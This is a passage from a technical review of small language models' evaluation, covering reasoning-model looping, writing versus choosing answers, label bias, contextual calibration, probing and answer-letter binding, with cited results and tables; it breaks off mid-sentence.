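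Newer models still have this problem. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from a high-school mathematics contest to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. In another comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, even though the 32-billion-parameter model whose outputs it had trained on looped in 4%.

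Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with an example. Suppose the training text takes the correct next step of a solution 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30%. A weak model can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, so the best it can do in training is to divide the 70% equally among the five. Each step then gets 14%, while restating the fact still gets 30%. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, returns to nearly the same point, and restates it again. Raising the temperature gets the model out of the loop, but the model still assigns the correct step too little probability, so its solutions remain unnecessarily long.

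Vreš and colleagues tested GaMS 1B with greedy decoding, which encourages repetition. The simplifications it wrote were short, so it had less opportunity to repeat itself than it would have had in a page of mathematics.

### Writing an answer versus choosing one

The most direct way to compare the two skills is to give the same models the same questions twice, once asking for a written answer and once offering a choice. Hu and Frank (2024) did this in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* with 13 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, five of which had fewer than 3 billion.

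Hu and Frank started from a problem in child psychology. A child may fail a test because the instructions are confusing or the answer is hard to put into words, despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would lower the scores of weaker language models more than those of stronger ones.

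One of their tasks was to complete a grid of digits:

```
[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]
[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]
[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [
```

The answer is 8 2 3. The middle digit stays the same along each row, and every row takes its outer digits from the same two sets of three. In the written version, the model had to produce exactly these digits. In the choice version, Hu and Frank scored a fixed list of answers by likelihood.

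The other task used trick questions, and the choice was between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but the answer that first comes to mind is $3.

Writing the answer was generally harder than choosing it. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds. If c is a model's accuracy at choosing and w its accuracy at writing, then

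gap = ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(w / (1 − w))

A model that gets 60% right when choosing an answer and 30% right when writing one has a log-odds gap of 1.25. If those scores are 90% and 80%, the gap is 0.81.

On the digit grids, the gap shrank as models grew, and the interaction between model size and test method was statistically significant (z = 2.631, p = 0.009). The gap also tended to shrink on the trick questions, but the interaction was not significant. Larger models tended to give the tempting answer, while small ones often wrote something that was neither the right answer nor the tempting one, so accuracy did not simply rise with size. The Pythia models were an exception on both tasks, as their gap stayed roughly flat from 1 to 12 billion parameters. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because Pythia trained on about a tenth as much data as the other models.

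The gap doesn't necessarily show hidden ability. A model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing among four options, but it will almost never write the right digits by accident. If it does so 1% of the time, its gap is 3.5, larger than in either example above. Some of the shrinkage on the digit grids could come from small models guessing, since the choice format keeps their scores above zero. The result is good evidence that exact answers are harder to write than to choose, but weaker evidence that small models can solve the problems they fail to answer in writing.

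Hu and Frank also tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, at ten stages of its training. Its score on the digit grids rose earlier and faster when it chose an answer than when it wrote one (z = 2.639, p = 0.008). Guessing could contribute to this pattern too.

### Why GPT-4 wrote better than it chose

An earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including summarisation, dialogue and common-sense questions. Human raters judged whether each written answer was acceptable. In a separate test, models and people chose the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them, and on seven of those datasets both models did.

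The difficulty of the wrong options explains part of the disagreement. In the summarisation task, West and colleagues used correct summaries of other articles as easy wrong options, and GPT-4 picked the right summary every time. To make hard ones, they swapped up to two names or other details in the source article for similar ones from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version, which produced a fluent summary with a subtle error. With these options, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, just below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

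A score that low suggests that something about the wrong summaries led the model to choose them. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had written them itself, while people had written the correct ones. In a separate comparison, human raters also often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, citing their style and detail, but people were still accurate when they had to spot the errors.

Hu and Frank raise the same objection to this study, arguing that West and colleagues made choosing harder than necessary by designing some of the options to expose weaknesses. West and colleagues built such options for only two of the datasets, but some of the others already had difficult ones. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, uses wrong endings that were selected because they fooled earlier models.

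The standard for written answers also differed. Hu and Frank accepted only the exact digits, whereas West and colleagues accepted any answer that most raters found reasonable. A writer can produce an acceptable summary by leaving out a detail they would have got wrong, but someone choosing between two summaries may have to judge that detail.

This freedom is even clearer in stories. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house. When West and colleagues asked how often one of them, Bob, had sketched it, GPT-4 said once. It had not needed to answer that question to write the story.

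West and colleagues expected weaker models to show an even larger gap, partly because GPT-3.5 often had a larger one than GPT-4, but they did not test small models. Muckatira and colleagues provide a closer comparison for small models. They gave four models the openings of 50 simple stories and had GPT-4 grade the continuations. Their own 165-million-parameter model did about as well on grammar and creativity as a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but it scored 0.49 when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives 0.50.

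The story scores overstated small models' ability for the same reason that West and colleagues' scores did. In one story, a hungry man named Todd buys the ingredients for hamburgers. In Pythia 160M's continuation, Todd turns "the ham into a turkey", which is grammatical and creative but makes no sense.

### Comparing sentences versus answering questions about them

Hu and Frank's other comparison used only choice tasks, so it separates the difficulty of choosing from the difficulty of following a prompt. They used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the direct version, a model succeeded if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the prompted version, the model saw both sentences, numbered, and had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was more grammatical. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

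They made a similar comparison for word prediction, using passages whose last word is predictable only from the whole passage. In the direct version, they measured the probability of that word after the passage. In the prompted version, they first asked what word was most likely to come next.

Direct measurement generally gave better results than prompting on both tasks, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This interaction between method and model size was strong for word prediction (t = 7.654, p = 0.005) but only just significant for grammar (z = 1.995, p = 0.0461). On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored barely above chance when prompted, so their gap did not narrow.

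This comparison avoids the guessing problem that affects the digit grids, because both versions of the grammar test offer two options and random guessing scores 50% on either. The scores can differ only if the sentence probabilities contain information that is missing from the model's answer of "1" or "2". This could happen if a small model is biased toward one answer symbol, a common failure with numbered and lettered options.

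The evidence is more limited for small models because Pythia is the only family with more than one model below 3 billion parameters. Its gap stayed about the same across model sizes on three of the four tasks. The tests show that small models lose accuracy when they have to answer questions about sentences, but provide little evidence on whether a 3-billion-parameter model loses less than a 1-billion-parameter model. Labelled demonstrations might have made the answer format clearer, but Hu and Frank used none.

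Muckatira and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks. They used likelihood scoring to test their own models and several others. The table shows accuracy with no demonstrations. In the first four tasks the model compares pieces of ordinary text, and in the last three it compares label words.

| Model | Grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | Practical solution (PIQA) | Cause or effect (COPA) | Science answer (ARC-Easy) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Entailment, 2 labels (RTE) | Entailment, 3 labels (MNLI) |
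|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| OPT 125M | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| OPT 350M | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
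| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Every model scored well above chance on all four tasks where the options were ordinary text, but most scores on the label tasks were close to chance. Small models can therefore choose from a fixed set of options, at least when the right choice is also the more natural piece of text.

The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so the label words may not be the whole reason. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is probably harder than spotting an incorrect plural. OPT 1.3B, the English model from which Vreš and colleagues built GaMS 1B, scored 0.82 on sentiment with no examples, which would be unlikely if it were generally unable to classify. On entailment it did no better than guessing.

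Adding demonstrations did not help these models much. Muckatira and colleagues tried one to four demonstrations on simplified versions of seven of their tasks, including all three with label words. With four demonstrations, the average score of Pythia 1B rose from 0.59 to 0.60, while that of their own 165-million-parameter model fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Guessing would average 0.44.

### Topic labels and translations in 204 languages

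*The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) compares classification and generation across model sizes, using two datasets built from the same sentences. In SIB-200, the model picks a sentence's topic from seven options, such as health and sports. In Flores-200, it translates the sentence, in this case into English. The team tested 14 multilingual models with about 0.5 to 7.5 billion parameters. They include XGLM and BLOOM, which are base models, and BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM.

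They scored topic labels by likelihood and translations by BLEU, and fitted a straight line to each family's scores against model size. The table gives the slopes, with both metrics on a scale from 0 to 1. "Seen" languages were in a model's pre-training data, as far as its documentation shows.

| Task and family | No demonstrations, seen | No demonstrations, unseen | Two-shot, seen | Two-shot, unseen |
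|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, XGLM | 0.0145 | 0.0071 | 0.0294 | −0.0050 |
| Topic, BLOOM | 0.0002 | −0.0038 | 0.0561 | 0.0419 |
| Topic, BLOOMZ | 0.0254 | 0.0126 | 0.0718 | 0.0502 |
| Translation, XGLM | 0.0254 | 0.0041 | 0.0054 | 0.0028 |
| Translation, BLOOM | 0.0101 | 0.0066 | 0.0154 | 0.0098 |

Without demonstrations, model size made little difference to topic classification. With demonstrations, five of the six slopes were clearly positive, all except XGLM on unseen languages. Four were more than twice as steep as any classification slope reported for the same model family without demonstrations. All eight translation slopes were positive, but most were tiny.

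Classification scores rose more steeply partly because the small models did badly. Demonstrations lowered the smaller models' scores in four of six cases, counting seen and unseen languages separately for each of the three model families. Larger models made better use of demonstrations in five of the six. The drop was largest in languages with little available text. Scores also didn't always rise with size. For example, BLOOM with 1.1 billion parameters did worse at topic classification than the version with 560 million.

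The translation results don't support the idea that small models are good at generation. Pokharel and colleagues describe translation quality as poor overall. Two demonstrations improved BLOOM's translations but worsened those of XGLM and BLOOMZ at every size. Pokharel and colleagues left BLOOMZ out of the table's translation rows because its instruction training had included part of Flores-200, so its scores may partly reflect earlier exposure to the benchmark.

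The two-shot classification prompts had two examples of each topic, or 14 in total, while the two-shot translation prompts had only two examples. F1 and BLEU also measure different things, so a slope of 0.01 on one isn't equivalent to a slope of 0.01 on the other. It is therefore safest to compare results within each task. Demonstrations made model size matter more for classification, but not consistently for translation.

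Even the largest models were unreliable in some languages. Models of about 7 billion parameters had an F1 of only 0.32 for topic classification in Croatian, which is closely related to Slovene and was not in the listed training data. GaMS 1B's difficulty may come from the language as well as the task, although its developers continued its training on Slovene.

### Exact answers are hard to write too

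Small models can struggle with arithmetic problems that need a written solution, which suggests that generation as such is not easy for them. Farid tested Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model with about 600 million parameters, on the word problems of GSM8K. Within a fixed length limit, its accuracy was highest at 0.6, the temperature its developer recommends. At lower temperatures, it repeated the same step until it reached the limit.

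Looping is more common on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 13% of its greedy responses to the easiest third of their contest problems and 51% of those to the hardest third. The model repeated grammatical sentences about the problem without solving it.

Exact requirements can reverse the generative AI paradox. West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for text that met precise rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its own output followed such rules than at following them. Because GPT-4 is a large model, this result supports the general point about exact answers but doesn't show how the gap changes with size.

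Two other distinctions are therefore more useful than the one between generation and classification. The first is between tasks that accept many outputs, such as writing a story or simplifying a sentence, and tasks with one right answer, such as adding numbers or labeling sentiment. The second is between predicting ordinary text and answering a question about it. For example, comparing two sentences by their probability is close to what pre-training rewards, unlike naming the better one as "1" or "2".

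Vreš and colleagues' two main tests differed in both respects. In the simplification task, many different sentences were acceptable and the model could continue a familiar kind of text, while SI-NLI required an abstract judgement with one right answer. GaMS 1B could therefore have done better on simplification without being particularly good at generation.

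## What mistakes do small models make when they classify?

A small model can choose the wrong label because it is biased toward certain words or has trouble with the answer format. Evaluators can correct some of these errors without training the model, which often raises accuracy on sentiment and topic tasks by 10 points or more. Even with these corrections, small base models stay close to chance on entailment, which suggests that they cannot judge whether one sentence follows from another.

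### The right answer in the wrong words

Likelihood scoring prevents invalid predictions like those GaMS 1B gave on SI-NLI. But the model still spreads its probability over every possible string, so wordings that aren't among the candidate labels can affect how those labels compare.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named after an effect in which several wordings of the same answer divide its probability. The paper illustrates it with a question about what someone could use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. This leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "puddle" can get a higher probability.

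*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from strings outside the list can't change the prediction when their total probability is less than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives "positive" 0.55 and "negative" 0.30, leaving 0.15 for everything else. Even if all 0.15 belonged to synonyms of "negative", the total for "negative" would be only 0.45. But if "positive" has 0.12 and "negative" 0.08, the other 0.80 could easily reverse the result.

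Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its usual probability in that kind of task:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

Here x is the full question and x_domain is a short, uninformative ending, such as the word "because" in a question about causes. A rare phrase can now score highest if the question makes it much more likely than usual.

They tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, mostly without demonstrations. The adjusted score was the best or joint best on most of their 16 test sets at every model size. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, it raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 29% to 57%. On sentiment, the smallest model's average accuracy over 15 prompt templates rose only from 57% to 59%, while the largest GPT-2's rose from 57% to 70%.

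The correction can also lower accuracy. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, it reduced the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5%. A baseline that ignored the passage and the question scored 62.2%. The uncorrected model probably scored higher because it favoured the more common answer, a preference the correction removed.

It is less clear that competition between wordings explains the gains. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the cause-and-effect sentences in COPA. Normally a model might compare "it was crowded" with "it was 3 a.m." as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 a.m. so". Both options end in the same words, so competition between wordings can't favour either one.

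If competition were the main problem, plain probability scoring should do better on the reversed sentences. Scores rose for four of the eight model sizes, including from 69% to 73% for the largest GPT-2, but did not change for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and fell slightly for the other three. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the primary cause of the lower scores, and suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which could hide some of the improvement. Even so, these mixed results are fairly weak support for their conclusion.

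### Favouring a label whatever the input says

The model is biased toward some label words before it reads the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found three such biases in GPT-3, mostly by studying its 2.7-billion-parameter version.

Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often in the demonstrations. Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although the test set was balanced.

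These biases can make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, the model's average accuracy fell from 36% with no demonstrations to 26% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that drops like this occurred because the model often repeated the only label in the prompt.

Common-token bias is a tendency, learned in pre-training, to predict words that are frequent in ordinary text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", even though the two topics were equally common in the data. Across the 14 labels, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and how often the model chose it was 0.67.

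The same biases affect short written answers as well as classification. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model four examples, then asked it to complete factual statements, such as where a person was born. The model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time.

A biased model may still distinguish the inputs well. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave a high probability of "positive" to many negative reviews, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced frequent errors. But it gave even higher probabilities to the positive reviews, so moving the cut-off to 0.68 would have given an accuracy of 94%.

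### Changing the order of the demonstrations

Recency bias suggests that the order of the demonstrations should affect accuracy, and the effect can be very large. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the 2.7-billion-parameter model classified sentiment with 88.5% accuracy when a negative example came before a positive one. Swapping the two reduced accuracy to 51.3%.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied this more systematically in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders. For most models, they ran all 24 orders for each of five randomly chosen sets of demonstrations, but they did fewer runs with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because it was expensive. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. In the Subj task, the model classifies a sentence as subjective or objective.

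| Model | Sentiment (SST-2) | Subjectivity (Subj) | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) | 49.7 (2.7) |
| GPT-2, 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) | 48.8 (2.6) |
| GPT-2, 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) | 53.2 (2.0) |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) | 55.0 (1.4) |
| GPT-3, 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) | 48.6 (1.9) |
| GPT-3, 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) | 70.8 (2.8) |
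| Always the commonest label | 50.9 | 50.0 | 52.7 |

The order of the examples barely affected the largest model's scores on sentiment, but its scores on subjectivity still varied a lot. A small spread can also mean that a model does poorly in every order. The smallest GPT-2 had the most consistent scores on subjectivity because it did little better than guessing.

An order of demonstrations that works well for one model can work badly for another. One order gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 an accuracy of 88.7%, but the 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 51.6% with the same prompt. Adding more demonstrations raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce how much it varied between orders. Comparing model sizes using only one prompt is therefore risky, because its order may happen to suit one of the models.

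Most of the bad orders made the model predict one label far more often than the other. Lu and colleagues used this to choose better orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model generate new inputs and classify them under each order, then kept the orders that gave a balanced mix of labels. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's accuracy on sentiment from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method depends on the true labels being roughly balanced, as they are in SST-2.

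Example order explains much less of the failure on entailment. When Lu and colleagues used labelled data to pick the best orders, models of up to 2.7 billion parameters reached 74–90% on sentiment but only 53–58% on the entailment task RTE, where always giving the most common label would score 52.7%. If these models could recognise entailment and failed only because of a bad order, the best orders should have raised their scores further.

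### Contextual calibration, step by step

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It measures the model's preference for each label on an input that contains no information, then removes that preference from its real predictions. The numbers below are invented.

1. Keep the demonstrations and replace the new review with "N/A". Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.2. "N/A" expresses no opinion, so the difference should reflect label bias.
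2. Put the real review back. Suppose the model now gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3.
3. Divide each probability by the one for "N/A". This gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for "positive" and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for "negative".
4. Divide both results by their total, 2.375, so that they add up to 1. "Positive" now has 0.37 and "negative" 0.63.

Calibration changes the prediction from positive to negative because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for "N/A". With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.8.

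Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three uninformative inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. The table shows percent accuracy with four demonstrations, before and after calibration, averaged over five sets of examples. AG News and DBPedia are topic tasks, and CB and RTE test entailment.

| Task | Labels | GPT-2, 1.5B | GPT-3, 2.7B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
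| SST-2 | 2 | 64.9 → 73.8 | 59.1 → 79.9 | 93.6 → 94.3 |
| AG News | 4 | 44.6 → 58.0 | 43.3 → 71.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 53.0 → 75.3 | 61.0 → 66.0 | 84.6 → 86.9 |
| TREC | 6 | 23.1 → 44.2 | 25.8 → 38.6 | 60.2 → 69.7 |
| CB | 3 | 40.0 → 55.4 | 43.5 → 54.2 | 45.2 → 60.7 |
| RTE | 2 | 53.2 → 57.5 | 44.0 → 54.5 | 58.7 → 60.4 |

Calibration raised all 18 averages. The mean gain was about 14 points for each of the smaller models and 9 for the largest. On AG News, the calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the uncalibrated 175-billion-parameter one, by 71% to 61%. Comparing raw scores would therefore exaggerate the difference in what the two models can do on this task.

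The results for CB and RTE are less encouraging. Before calibration, both smaller models scored below or near what they would get by always giving the most common label, which Lu and colleagues put at 51.8% for CB and 52.7% for RTE. Calibration raised their scores only slightly above that. The gains on CB look large mainly because the uncalibrated scores were so low.

Calibration can also reduce accuracy, and without demonstrations it lowered GPT-2's score on CB from 44.6% to 17.9%. The method works only if the model's output for "N/A" is a good estimate of its bias on real inputs. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that this estimate can be inaccurate for tasks with several sentences per input, such as entailment. The result also depends on which uninformative text is used. In a one-shot sentiment test, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the uninformative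 input and 79.4% with "the man."

Calibration does not remove the effect of the order of the demonstrations either. Lu and colleagues applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with two demonstrations and found that accuracy rose substantially but still varied widely between prompts.

### Calibration since 2025

The method has a practical limit when labels consist of several tokens, because differences in label length create a bias of their own. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by calibrating the probability of the whole label.

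The computation needed for calibration is a problem when the demonstrations change with every input, as *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The bias depends on the demonstrations, so each new set needs its own estimate. If each estimate uses three uninformative inputs, every answer takes four runs of the model instead of one. Calibrating GaMS 1B would have required these extra runs, because its demonstrations changed with every test item.

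*RBCorr* (2026) has the most relevant recent result for small models. It estimates a model's bias from sets of 100 examples and corrects for it. With few-shot prompts, the correction reduced bias for every model and dataset, and accuracy either rose or stayed the same. The correction was especially effective for smaller models, but the small models in the comparison with contextual calibration were from the Llama 3.1 family, which starts at 8 billion parameters. For models under 3 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 are still among the most detailed.

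Another method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the model's average predictions on a batch of real inputs. This avoids artificial text such as "N/A", but if the average leans towards "positive", the model may favour that label or the batch may really be mostly positive. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tests several calibrations on ordinary language models and on diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. It treats batch calibration as a way to locate the bias, not as a deployable fix.

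### A toy model of hidden ability

The following simple model is only an illustration, but it shows how label bias can hide a real ability. Suppose a classifier gives each review a score and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The score is the sum of three parts:

- a signal, which is +m for a positive review and −m for a negative one
- a label bias b, which is the same for every review
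- random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1

The classifier is right about a positive review with probability Φ(m + b) and about a negative one with probability Φ(m − b), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If half the reviews are positive, then

accuracy = ½[Φ(m + b) + Φ(m − b)]

| Signal m | Accuracy with no bias | Accuracy with b = 3 |
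|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A classifier with a signal of 1 and a bias of 3 scores close to chance, but it would get 84% right without the bias. Bias can also make smooth progress look sudden. With a bias of 3, raising the signal from 0 to 2 adds only 8 points to accuracy, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds 34. If the signal grew steadily with model size and the bias stayed the same, accuracy would remain near chance for a while and then rise quickly.

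A classifier with no signal scores 50% with or without bias, so calibration can help show whether a model lacks signal or has a signal hidden by bias. *RBCorr* similarly argues that if removing the bias from a real model hardly improves accuracy, something else is the main problem.

We can apply the toy model roughly to the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose sentiment accuracy rose from 59% to 80% after calibration. That corresponds to a signal of about 0.8 and a bias of about 1.7. Its calibrated score of 54.5% on RTE, an entailment task, corresponds to a signal of only 0.1. These estimates treat an average over several prompts as a single prompt and assume that calibration removed all the bias. Still, the difference is large, with a useful signal for sentiment and almost none for entailment.

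### Reading the model's internal state

Calibration only adjusts the probabilities a model gives to labels. The network might also contain information about the input that doesn't affect those probabilities. Amini and Ciaramita (2023), in *In-Context Probing*, looked for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state.

The researchers used Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In three separate tasks, the models had to decide whether two medical questions mean the same thing, whether evidence supports a claim about climate change, and whether a tweet contains hate speech. Flan-T5's instruction training had not included the datasets for any of these tasks.

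For the probe, each prompt had an instruction and an input but no demonstrations. The model turned the prompt's N tokens into vectors r₁ to r_N, and the main version of the probe added these up and chose the label with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax over labels c of [w_c · (r₁ + … + r_N) + a_c]

Training changed the weights w_c and the constants a_c but not the language model. Amini and Ciaramita compared the probe with ordinary few-shot prompting, with and without contextual calibration.

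The small models usually scored close to random when prompted. With a probe they did much better, and sometimes matched the prompted scores of larger models. On the climate and hate-speech tasks, the probe clearly beat even calibrated prompting for the small models, so a constant preference for one label can't be the whole reason that prompting failed.

The probe was also less sensitive to wording. Amini and Ciaramita wrote five versions of each instruction. On the climate task, minor changes could push even the prompted 11-billion-parameter model close to chance, but they affected the probe's scores much less.

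These results show that a small model's internal state contains information that can help predict the label, but not that the model could have used this information by itself, because the probe also learns from labels. The probe used about 170 labelled examples on average, while the prompts contained three demonstrations. It may have learned, for instance, which features of the text go with hate speech and how to combine them into a decision. A sum of word representations probably reveals a lot about a tweet's vocabulary, which may be enough to recognise many hateful tweets without understanding them.

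### Why answer letters are harder

With lettered options, a model also has to match its answer to the right letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* calls this ability symbol binding.

One of its examples is a food question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order. GPT-3 chose "A", which was pizza. When French beans came first instead, GPT-3 still chose "A".

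To measure symbol binding, the study gave models the same question with its options in every possible order. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. If a model picks the same answer in 18 of them, regardless of its position, it scores 75% on that question. A model that always outputs "A" scores 25%, because each answer is listed first in six of the 24 orders. The score doesn't depend on whether the chosen answer is correct, so a model can have good symbol binding and poor knowledge.

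On 100 science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, and two models that OpenAI developed from it did much better still: Codex, trained further on code, and the largest InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions. Training on code may help models learn symbol binding because programs constantly use short names to refer to other things.

Stronger binding between letters and answers changed which scoring method worked best. With five demonstrations on OpenBookQA, the dataset the questions came from, GPT-3 scored 57% with its best likelihood method and 41% with letters. Codex scored 66% with likelihood and 83% with letters. Codex started from GPT-3's weights, so the difference must come from its further training, not its size.

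The results in *OLMES* fit this account. Among 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the weaker half were generally near chance on hard science questions when they had to answer with a letter, but above chance with likelihood scoring. The stronger models did better with letters. One 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, began to learn the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens of training, though likelihood scoring showed that it had some of the tested knowledge before then.

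Model size did not determine which method worked better here either. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored best with letters on five of the ten tasks, while several 7-billion-parameter models scored better with likelihood on every task.

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in 22 newer models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters and found that the better format depends heavily on the task. Without demonstrations, the models averaged 89% with letters and 63% with likelihood on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the ending of a passage, they averaged 34% with letters and 71% with likelihood. Many science questions require comparing the options, whereas choosing an ending is close to ordinary next-token prediction.

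The next table shows five of their smaller models. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with no demonstrations and then with ten. Both tasks have about four options per question, so guessing would score around 25%.

| Model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, likelihood | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 81 → 84 | 52 → 71 | 30 → 43 | 51 → 51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 67 → 38 | 55 → 70 | 25 → 26 | 63 → 63 |
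| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 75 → 74 | 62 → 68 | 25 → 35 | 60 → 59 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 92 → 93 | 60 → 80 | 29 → 59 | 63 → 64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 85 → 85 | 61 → 73 | 25 → 39 | 73 → 74 |

The base model Qwen3 0.6B can use answer letters despite its small size. It scored 81% on ARC-Easy with letters and no demonstrations, well above the larger Llama 3.2 1B. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's preference for a format depends partly on the formats in its training data, which could explain why two models of similar size scored so differently.

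Ten demonstrations lowered the ARC-Easy accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.2 1B by 29 points with letter scoring but raised it by 15 points with likelihood scoring. A team that tested only one scoring method would not see that the method determines whether demonstrations appear to help or harm this model.

Copying may explain the drop. The ten demonstrations add ten answer letters to the prompt, and a model with weak symbol binding may repeat a frequent or recent one instead of finding the letter for its own answer. Counting how often the model chose each letter could confirm this, but accuracy figures alone can't. The gain with likelihood may also come partly from format. The zero-shot likelihood prompt contained only the question, while the demonstrations showed that a short answer should follow.

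Because the better format varies, *OLMES* recommends testing each model with both and reporting the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this rule for several of its tests. The rule makes comparisons between small and large models fairer, but the reported score no longer shows whether a model can answer in the form a particular application needs.

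## Do small models learn the labelling rule from the examples?

A model can label a film review correctly while ignoring which label went with which example, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it learned the rule from the prompt or already knew it. Experiments that alter the examples suggest that models under 3 billion parameters mostly recognise tasks from their pre-training data. They learn new rules weakly, and mainly when the task is easy.

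Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two abilities task recognition and task learning. A model that relies only on task recognition satisfies

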